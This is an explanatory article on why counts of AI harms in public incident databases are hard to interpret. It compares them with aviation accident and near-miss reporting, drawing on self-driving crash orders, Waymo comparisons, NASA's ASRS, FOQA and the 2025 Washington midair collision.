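# Detecting and counting AI harms, compared with air crashes

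## What has to happen before a harm is counted?

An AI harm is an injury, financial loss, rights violation or other damage to which an artificial intelligence system contributed. Reported cases include fatal collisions of self-driving cars, frauds that relied on faked video of a real person, and suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Several groups collect such cases in public incident databases, mostly from news articles. The yearly totals in these databases have risen steeply, which could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people use AI, or that newspapers report a larger share of the harm.

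Air travel statistics take the same form but have much less of this problem. IATA (2026), the trade association of the world's airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. People notice when an airliner is wrecked, and airline schedules give the number of flights, so dividing accidents by flights produces a meaningful rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights.

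Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take with another medicine, and the chatbot gives a figure that is too high. The person takes that dose, feels ill for two days and blames a stomach bug. This is a silent error, a wrong AI output that someone uses without noticing that it is wrong. Unlike an air crash, it leaves no wreckage to prompt an investigation.

Users often don't comment on an AI's errors. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 62,557 of them, and 79% of those were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. That share is partly due to short conversations, because a user who sends only one message has no later message to complain in. Among longer conversations, it was 50%.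 When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the old questions to newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Most of these failures surely hurt nobody, but anyone who relied on complaints to find them would miss most of them.

### The six steps

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters, all of which a harm must pass to be counted in a public database.

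The first step is detection, in which a person or an automatic system notices that a harm or a dangerous event has occurred. If the painkiller had strained the person's liver slightly without causing symptoms, the case would have ended there. The second step is attribution, the judgement that an AI system was involved in the harm or contributed to it. The case ended at this step because the person noticed being ill but suspected a stomach bug, and so did not reread the old chat.

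If a doctor does ask the right question and the chatbot comes up, the third step is recording. Someone has to create a record of the harm, and the record has to survive. A deleted conversation or a medical note that reads only "took too much" leaves little evidence. The fourth step is disclosure, when the record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer who files a public complaint. A case that a company settles confidentially does not get past this step. The fifth step is capture, when a database's editors or software pick up the report. They may miss an article in a language that none of the database's contributors read.

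Finally, the report has to fit the scope of the database, and databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from volunteers, accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event". The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, files events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as hazards. A near miss can therefore count as an incident in the first database but not in the second.

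Ascertainment is the process by which an event comes to be counted. The ascertainment probability is the chance that an event of a given kind will be counted if it happens.

### Unnoticed and unreported

An event can be missing from the count because nobody noticed it, or because somebody noticed it and did not report it. People often call both kinds "unreported", but only the second is underreporting in the strict sense. A legal duty to report, or protection for whistleblowers, can bring in events that people already know about, but events that nobody noticed stay missing until someone looks for them. The painkiller case falls between the two, because the patient noticed an illness but had no AI harm to report. A reporting duty would have changed nothing there.

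Epidemiologists make a similar distinction but divide the cases slightly differently. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, use "under-ascertainment" for infected people who never see a doctor and "underreporting" for those who do see one but whose infection the doctor misses or fails to notify. Their "underreporting" therefore includes some infections that nobody recognised. They warn that other authors define the terms differently, so two figures for "underreporting" may not measure the same thing.

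The invisible failures in the chatbot study come from both gaps. In one common pattern, the user accepts a confident wrong answer, so nobody notices the failure. In the most frequent pattern, the user abruptly leaves. Many of those users may well have seen that the answer was bad and not bothered to say so. It isn't always possible to tell from a transcript alone whether the user noticed.

### From events to records

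Three quantities determine how many true events end up on record:

recorded events = exposure × true rate × ascertainment probability

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as the number of flights or conversations. The true rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, including events nobody knows about. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues both point out that raw incident counts don't separate exposure from the true rate.

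The last term is itself a product, with one factor for each step. Each factor is the probability that an event passes that step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. For example, the second factor is the probability that someone attributes a harm to AI given that someone has detected it, and the third is the probability that a record survives given detection and attribution. The order of the steps can vary, because a company may have stored the conversation long before anybody notices a problem in it. The product is the same in any order, as long as each factor is conditional on the steps already passed.

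Some invented but unexceptional numbers show how fast the losses add up.

| Step | Chance of passing, given the earlier steps | Events remaining from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 200 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 100 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 20 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 10 |
| Scope | 1 | 10 |

Each step lets through at least 20% of the events that reach it, and every captured case fits the definition. But the database holds only 1 event in 100, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Fixing one step would still leave most events out. If a law required everyone with a record to disclose it, the fourth factor would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the database would hold 50 of the 1,000 events. Of the 950 still missing, 800 would be missing because nobody noticed them or nobody suspected AI.

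Public health agencies do the same calculation in reverse to estimate total infections from reported cases. In a worked example from Gibbons and colleagues, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 55% of those cases are reported to the authorities. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections. The method requires an estimate for every step, which nobody has for most AI harms.

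When each harm has only a small chance of being recorded, the record can also be empty even though harms have occurred. If that chance is 1 in 100, fifty separate harms of some kind would leave no entry about 60% of the time. Abraham and colleagues therefore call the first phase in their scheme "no evidenced occurrence" and stress that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting and does not guarantee that the harm is absent.

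### Which events get through

The 1 in 100 is an average, and the probability can differ greatly between kinds of harm. Suppose two kinds of harm each occur 1,000 times. One is sudden and dramatic, with an ascertainment probability of 0.5, and the other is slow and private, with a probability of 0.01. The record will show 500 cases of the first and 10 of the second, and a reader would conclude that 98% of the harms are dramatic. This distortion, which arises because some kinds of event are more likely to be counted than others, is called ascertainment bias.

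Mengesha and colleagues expect this problem to be severe in AI databases, because the same features make an event more or less likely to get through several steps, and the effects multiply. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user that spreads on social media is likely to be included. They expect a much lower chance for a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, and the lender may replace the system before anyone identifies the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, makes the same point about dependency and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

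Two further measures, both from medicine, describe how well a detection method works. They are defined in guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance from the CDC, the US public health agency. Sensitivity is the share of true events that the method finds. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged events that are true. For example, a company's automatic filter might flag 200 conversations as harmful, of which reviewers confirm 150, and miss another 850 harmful conversations. Its sensitivity would be 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, and its positive predictive value would be 150 out of 200, or 75%.

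The company can work out the first figure by checking its own flags, but not the second, which depends on the 850 cases it has not seen. Measuring sensitivity requires outside information about the true total, such as a second independent list or a random check of unflagged cases. For a whole reporting system, sensitivity equals the average ascertainment probability. Real databases also contain false entries and duplicates, which an analyst has to remove before the identity above applies.

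### When a trend can be trusted

A count that misses 99% of events can still track change, but only if the share it misses stays the same. If the ascertainment probability is 0.01 in both years, it cancels when one year's recorded rate is divided by the other's, leaving the ratio of the true rates. Both CDC and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this.

Suppose a chatbot causes 10 harms per million conversations in its first year, and 5% of them reach the record. The recorded rate is then 0.5 per million. The next year, the developer improves the system and the true rate falls by 30%, to 7 per million. But a few lawsuits make the news, doctors start to ask about chatbots, and the ascertainment probability doubles to 10%. The recorded rate is now 0.7 per million, 40% higher than the year before, even though the product became safer. If the number of conversations also tripled, the raw count would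 rise more than fourfold.

A recorded rate follows the true rate only if the probability that a harm is recorded stays the same, which requires a stable definition of the event and a stable mix of dramatic and quiet harms. The analyst also has to measure exposure in the same way throughout. If the analyst uses only raw counts, exposure itself must also stay constant, and for AI it clearly has not. CDC lists the usual reasons that a surveillance system's sensitivity changes as heightened awareness, which has been considerable for AI, new diagnostic tests and changes in the method of surveillance.

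Even in aviation, the standard for counting an accident has changed in practice. Under IATA's rules, an event can qualify as an accident if it causes more than $1 million in damage, and IATA has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005. Because repairs cost more now, the count includes milder accidents than it used to, and the published figures understate how much safer flying has become.

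Reporting delays also make the most recent months look safer than they were. In the 75 self-driving-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, reports came an average of 170 days after the event. A fair comparison allows the same amount of time for reports to arrive after each period.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much measures of one harm can differ. They studied conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. A search of the OECD monitor for related incidents returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They also used company figures and surveys to estimate the number of harmful conversations, which rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7.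 Exposure, meaning all conversations in which users sought such support, roughly tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate depends heavily on applying OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and their model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

The AI Incident Database publishes the best-known count of AI harms in general. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If AI use doubled over that time, the true rate of incidents per use fell by about 22% if the share of incidents it recorded stayed the same, but rose by 55% if that share halved.

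The share of harms that gets recorded is likely to change over time, and it could rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public attention brings in more reports just as usage grows, while incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, which would mean that the trend in harms is worse than the counts show. Counts can also depend heavily on a few publishers. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, one independent research site supplies more records than any other source. If that site hired more staff, the registry would grow even if the agents behaved as before.

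## Why is a fatal air crash almost never missed?

An AI harm is counted only if it passes all six steps. A fatal airliner crash has to pass the same steps, but for most of them, any one of several people or systems could complete the step alone. If an airline tried to keep a crash quiet, the passengers' families, the air traffic controllers or the owner of the field where the plane came down would still raise the alarm.

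Suppose four such channels each detect 90% of crashes, independently of one another. All four would miss only one crash in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). The chances of failure multiply here, unlike in the funnel, where the chances of success multiply and the total shrinks. The true chance of a miss is higher, though still tiny, because real channels aren't fully independent. For example, a crash in a remote ocean has no witnesses and is also harder to track.

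### What makes a crash visible

The most obvious reason is the wreckage. An airliner weighs tens of tonnes, and people who know nothing about aviation can recognise its remains.

The airline also has a list of everyone on board, and most of those people have someone expecting them at their destination. Others would notice within hours that they were missing, even if nobody found the aircraft. There is no such list of the people who asked a chatbot about painkillers on a given day.

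Flight tracking narrows down the time and place of a crash. Controllers follow an airliner by radar and position reports, and they start to check on it when they lose contact. Radar doesn't reach far over the oceans, so since 2018 international standards have required airlines to track large passenger aircraft there at least every 15 minutes.

People killed in an air crash usually die during it or soon after, so their deaths are easy to attribute to it. Nobody has to search through months of a victim's life for a possible cause. The underlying fault can be much older. A Japan Airlines jumbo jet crashed in 1985 because of a faulty repair made seven years earlier, but the crash, which killed 520 people, was sudden and impossible to overlook.

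The law requires the operator to notify the authorities of a crash. The owner also has a financial reason to report it, because an airliner can be worth more than $100 million and an insurer won't pay for an unreported loss. Claims from the passengers' families create further records.

Finally, an independent body investigates the crash. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which doesn't regulate airlines and so has no regulatory decisions to defend. Under international rules, the country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, who can object if the lead investigator leaves something out. The final report gives the findings and the causes or contributing factors, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation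 provisions in Annex 13*.

### What the law counts as an accident

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international definition of an accident. IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes its opening. For a crewed aircraft, an accident is an occurrence associated with the aircraft's operation, between the time anyone boards with the intention of flight and the time all such people have disembarked. At least one of three conditions must also hold:

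- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it or from direct exposure to jet blast, in the wording that Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau uses.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

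Under the last condition, a loss counts even without any wreckage, body or known cause. An aircraft counts as missing once the official search has ended without locating the wreckage, according to *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI). Under the same definitions, an injury counts as fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident.

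This definition suits fatal crashes, which aviation records almost completely, but it leaves out some other harms from flying. Long flights raise the risk of blood clots in the legs, which can travel to the lungs and kill a passenger days later. The passenger's doctor may never ask about the flight, and even if the doctor does, Annex 13 excludes deaths from natural causes.

*Part 830* of the US federal regulations (eCFR, 1988, since amended) requires the operator of a civil aircraft to notify the nearest NTSB office of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The duty applies to private owners as well as airlines, and it also covers a list of serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt.

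The US definition of an accident doesn't include missing aircraft, but an operator must still notify the NTSB when an aircraft is overdue and has probably had an accident. The operator must also file a written report within 10 days of an accident, or after seven days if an overdue aircraft is still missing.

Part 830 also requires the operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes over or releases them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, and they should first sketch or photograph how it lay if possible.

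### Why flights and hours are a sound denominator

Airlines can't easily fly passengers without creating records. They publish timetables and sell tickets, and controllers log the aircraft's movements. Maintenance rules require inspections after a certain number of flying hours or landings, so operators have to log both. These records exist whether or not anything goes wrong, and they cover the same flights that could have ended in an accident.

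Accident rates per flight and per hour measure slightly different things. Accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a ten-hour flight isn't ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. If two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies only one-hour routes and the other only ten-hour routes, their rates per million hours are 1 and 0.1. The long-haul airline looks ten times safer by the hour, although a passenger boarding either aircraft faces the same risk. Analysts usually prefer rates per flight for this reason, but they can calculate both and see how much the choice matters.

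IATA's figures for 2025 give a rate of about one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights. The counts of fatal accidents and flights are both close to complete, which is rare in any field of safety.

### Three hard cases

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 227 passengers and 12 crew. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to controllers, stopped transmitting less than an hour after take-off. Military radar and roughly hourly satellite signals later showed that the aircraft had turned back and flown on for about seven hours. Nobody witnessed the crash, and no wreckage was found for more than a year.

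The loss was nevertheless certain almost at once, because 239 people on a list hadn't arrived. Malaysia's aviation authority formally declared an accident in January 2015, six months before the first piece of debris washed up on the island of Réunion. Malaysian investigators concluded in 2018 that they could not determine the cause. The main wreckage and the recorders are still missing, according to Gartland's *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (2026). A ship resumed the search on December 6 and will spend a total of 60 days searching about 7,400 square kilometres, according to Gartland's *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (2026).

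Finding the recorders doesn't always settle the cause either. Investigators recovered both recorders after EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, killing 217 people. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash. The Egyptian authorities rejected this and argued for a mechanical fault. Nobody disputed that the crash had happened or how many people had died.

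A dispute about the cause of a crash can still affect which total includes it. IATA counted MH370 in its accident figures for 2014, but left Germanwings Flight 9525 out of its figures for 2015 because the co-pilot deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. If someone finds MH370's recorders and they show a deliberate act, then by the same reasoning the flight would be removed from the 2014 accident total, though the deaths would stay on record under a different heading.

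The claim is harder to defend for private flying. Suppose a pilot lands hard on a grass strip, bends the propeller and damages a wingtip and the landing gear. If nobody is seriously injured, this isn't an accident under Part 830, which excludes those kinds of damage from its definition of "substantial damage". If the landing also buckles the main structure of the wing, it is an accident and the pilot must notify the NTSB. But the pilot may also be the owner and the only witness. There is no passenger list, and an owner who pays for the repair privately doesn't need to file an insurance claim. The flying hours used to calculate accident rates are also less certain, because the US aviation regulator estimates them from a survey of aircraft owners.

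When an airliner crashes and kills people, the crash goes on record, usually the same day. Investigators usually find the cause too, but sometimes they can't establish it or agree on it. Minor accidents in private aircraft are easier to miss, because the count depends much more on one person's honesty.

### The reporting order for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the AI systems whose failures most resemble air crashes. A collision is sudden and leaves physical damage, and the car's sensors usually record it. The United States requires companies to report such crashes, as it does for aircraft, but reporting rules for most other AI systems are much weaker.

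The road safety regulator NHTSA first issued its reporting order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed but require the human driver to pay attention throughout.

A crash on a public road falls under the order if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The company's duty then depends on the result:

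| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the next month | No report |
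| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The 30-second rule avoids most arguments about attribution because nobody has to show that the software caused the crash, only that it was on. When a careless driver hits a robotaxi at a red light, the crash appears in the data if the damage is large enough. The order therefore counts crashes that involved automation, whether or not the software was at fault.

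The five days start when the company receives "notice", which under the order can be a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, even if the company hasn't verified it. Failure to report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was keeping these requirements unchanged and planned to make them a permanent regulation. Without one, the current order will expire in April 2028. The announcement, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), lists 106 companies that must report. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems.

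The two totals aren't equally complete. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet and usually learns of a crash immediately. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars don't, simply because it knows about more of them. Ranking manufacturers by these counts could therefore penalise those that detect crashes best.

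The 2025 amendment also made crash totals from before and after it hard to compare. It ended the requirement that companies report every crash of an automated driving system, including the minor ones at the bottom of the table. It also ended reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because the car needed towing, a change Consumer Reports objected to. The totals could therefore fall after June 2025 because of the new rules, even if the cars drove no better.

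Above all, the order doesn't collect the number of miles driven. Several commenters asked NHTSA to make the data more useful for research, but the agency replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates a particular company. A bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin would require companies to report their miles, as well as unplanned stops and instances of blocking emergency vehicles, both of which can cause harm without a collision.

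### Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers

Even with mileage data, a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has to account for the crashes that humans don't report. A robotaxi company must report a scrape that causes $1,500 of damage, but two human drivers may exchange phone numbers and drive away. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.

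Suppose police record 4 minor crashes per million miles for human drivers, but hear about only 40% of such crashes. The real human rate is then 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10. If a robotaxi company reports 8 per million miles, its cars crash 20% less often than human drivers, but comparing its figure with the police records would make them seem to crash twice as often.

There are other ways to make the two sides comparable. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, suggested comparing only collisions that human drivers would typically report. Only two of the collisions in its first million miles without a human driver qualified. Researchers can also focus on severe crashes, which are harder to hide from the police. There may be no good way to compare the mildest crashes. In 45% of the crashes that Waymo reported under the order, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists,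 the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo considers it impossible at present to compare these reliably with human drivers' crashes.

A recent Waymo comparison covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026. As EVwire, a trade newsletter, reported, Waymo's cars had 45 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same roads, 306 fewer with airbag deployment and 707 fewer with any injury. The company also gave these differences as percentages, which makes it possible to work out the approximate numbers behind them:

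| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The expected numbers start from police records. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study in the same series, combined police-reported crashes with state figures for miles travelled. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that the police miss. It does not adjust the rates for the other two categories.

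Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 862 to about 586, because the police would have known about only 68% of them. Waymo's 155 crashes would then be a reduction of 74%, eight percentage points less than with the correction. Waymo has far fewer crashes than expected either way, and the error in the 32% would have to be implausibly large to change that conclusion.

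The figure for serious injuries looks impressive even without correction, but it rests on only about three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. Waymo also did the analysis itself, and the order gives outsiders no mileage data to check it against. If a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate, even though its crashes are counted.

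## How does aviation find dangerous events that leave no wreck?

Eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights are too few to show where the next one is likely to happen. Airlines and regulators therefore also study the much more common events that could have ended in a crash, such as a dangerously steep approach or two aircraft passing a few hundred feet apart. These events leave no wreckage or missing people, and sometimes even the pilots don't notice them.

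Aviation finds these events in two ways. It asks people to report what they saw or did, and it records or observes flights whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong, much as hospitals can review patients' records and AI companies can search stored conversations.

### Reports in exchange for immunity

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident, and United shared the details only within the company. That December a TWA crew had a similar problem while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in its history of the American reporting system.

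The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national safety reporting programme in 1975. But pilots who admit mistakes to the FAA are confessing to the agency that can suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. ASRS analysts may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time (NASA).

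Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. Unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, NASA stamps the strip, sends it back and keeps no copy, so the pilot holds the only proof of having filed. That proof can be valuable. The FAA may still learn of a violation from someone else, such as a controller, but under the policy in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

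- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and descends to 4,000 feet instead of 5,000 has a strong reason to file a report and get immunity, because a controller has probably seen the error on radar. But immunity gives pilots no reason to report a near-mistake that broke no rule. The FAA acknowledges that some people file mainly to protect themselves, although it thinks this is becoming less common.

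NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023. The FAA nevertheless advises against using ASRS to measure trends, because the number of reports depends on how many people know about the system and choose to use it. It also depends on how many flights there are. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop doesn't show that the remaining flights were safer. NASA also doesn't check most of the accounts, and flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

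Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to their own company. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report, and the airline can't use an accepted report to discipline anyone. Air traffic controllers have an equivalent called ATSAP. Controllers must also file a mandatory occurrence report by the end of their shift after certain events, including a suspected loss of the required separation between aircraft, but they can't report events they don't notice.

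Totals from these programmes are hard to interpret. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, 2,079 reports describe 1,458 events, because several people can report the same event. Both totals were lower than the year before. The foundation saw this as encouraging, but it also plans to check for "reporting fatigue", which would also lower the totals.

### How a flight recording becomes an event

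Airliners continually record their own movements. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains how an airline can search these recordings for signs of danger, a practice known as FOQA. For example, an airline that wants to find aircraft coming in to land too steeply could set a limit of 1,000 feet per minute for the rate of descent on approach, one of the limits the FAA gives as an example.

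1. Sensors measure the aircraft's altitude, speed and many other values, mostly once per second. A device called a quick access recorder stores them. It can hold more than 2,000 kinds of measurement and, unlike the crash-proof "black box", it is designed for easy copying.
2. Mechanics collect the data during scheduled maintenance, or the aircraft transmits them wirelessly.
3. Software on the ground compares the values with the airline's limits. If the aircraft was descending at 1,300 feet per minute on approach, the software flags an event.
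4. Analysts check that the event is real. A damaged sensor can produce a false reading, and some unusual flying is deliberate. For example, an aircraft can seem to stray from its approach path because it is switching to a parallel runway.
5. A team of airline staff and pilots' representatives judges how serious the event was, without knowing who was flying. If they need to question the crew, a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, looks up the names and makes the call.
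6. Analysts combine the event with others. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the approach procedure there may be at fault. If only one type does, the airline might look at how it trains those pilots.

The software flags every recorded approach that exceeds the limit, even if the crew noticed nothing. The airline also knows how many approaches it searched, so it can calculate a rate, which ASRS can't provide. But someone has to choose the limit. A limit of 900 feet per minute would flag more harmless approaches, and one of 1,500 would miss some dangerous ones. Airlines can partly avoid this problem by plotting the maximum descent rate of every flight, which would show approaches getting steeper before any passed the limit.

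Recorders can't show everything that happens in a cockpit. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), observers ride along on ordinary flights and note how the crew handle problems and whether they follow procedures. An observer can see a captain skip a checklist on a flight that looks perfect in the data. But an audit covers only a sample of flights, and crews may behave better when someone is watching. The FAA surveyed 94 US airlines for *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) and found that 62 used ASAP, 33 used FOQA and 21 used LOSA.

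### Watching the distance between aircraft

Other systems detect aircraft that come too close to each other. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which picks up signals from nearby aircraft. It first warns the pilots with the words "Traffic, traffic". If the danger increases, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Flight recorders store these instructions, and ground receivers can also pick them up.

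The FAA also searches radar data. A program called ARIA examines every pair of aircraft that come within 8.33 nautical miles of each other horizontally. It calculates a risk score from how close they are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are closing, then sends the riskiest encounters to human reviewers. Another system, PDARS, joins radar readings into complete flight paths. The FAA uses it mainly to study how efficiently traffic flows, but analysts can also search it for aircraft that came within a chosen distance of each other.

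All of these methods were in use around Washington before January 2025, though not by every operator.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport with 64 people on board. The controller asked its pilots to switch to Runway 33, and they agreed. Their new path crossed a helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south on that route.

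In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy, chairwoman of the accident investigators, told Congress what happened in the last two minutes before a helicopter and a jet collided. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", which meant that the jet was going to turn. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The crew replied that they had the jet in sight, but they may have been looking at a different airplane. They asked for visual separation, which made them responsible for staying clear of the jet. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button, which blocked the key words. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

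The close calls before the collision were easier to miss than the collision itself, and NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compares how many of them people had reported with how many automatic systems had recorded. From February 2020 to October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, or about 18 a year. Four other FAA and NASA reporting systems held more reports, some of which may describe the same events. In an April 2024 ASRS report, a pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that the pilot never saw and the controllers hadn't mentioned.

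Eighteen reports a year is 1.5 a month. Radar recorded far more encounters than that, but the number depends on how close the aircraft had to be:

| System | Distance between airplane and helicopter | Encounters per month | Encounters per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 | 260 |
| PDARS | Up to 1,000 feet | 65.6 | 44 |
| PDARS | Up to 500 feet | 5.6 | 3.7 |
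| ARIA | Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 | 1.5 |

### What share of close calls did people miss?

If every report described an encounter that met the widest definition, 99.6% of those encounters went unreported. The same calculation gives 73% for encounters within 500 feet and about a third for the narrowest definition. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue that pilots reported almost nothing or that they reported most of the encounters that mattered.

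The widest definition includes many encounters that nobody had reason to report. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, which is called visual separation, and no minimum distance applies when they do. If a helicopter pilot watched an airliner pass half a mile away as planned, ARIA would still count the encounter, because radar data don't show whether visual separation was in use. In the terms used for surveillance systems, the wide definition has high sensitivity, since it includes nearly every dangerous encounter, but a low positive predictive value, since most of the encounters it includes were routine.

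A narrow definition, by contrast, can miss dangerous events. Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and closing fast can be in more danger than two flying parallel 1,000 feet apart, but a search for encounters within 1,000 feet would find only the second pair. This is why ARIA's risk score takes closing speed into account.

The ratios are also less precise than they look. PDARS covered only two helicopter routes, while ARIA covered the whole area around the airport, and the periods differ. The reports and radar encounters may also be different events. The five FAA and NASA reporting systems together averaged about 30 reports a year, or 2.5 a month, if none of the reports overlapped. That is more than the 2.2 encounters a month under the narrowest definition, so some people were probably reporting events that the definition excludes. To find the true share missed, an analyst would have to match each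 report to a radar encounter and decide which encounters were dangerous.

Collision-avoidance alerts were more misleading. Near the airport, TCAS issued 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, so Washington looked safer than a typical airport. But TCAS doesn't issue these advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, where it would give too many false alarms. The count therefore left out the last part of the approach, where the helicopter route crossed the path to Runway 33. Pilots still received the "Traffic, traffic" warning there, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to save those warnings for FOQA.

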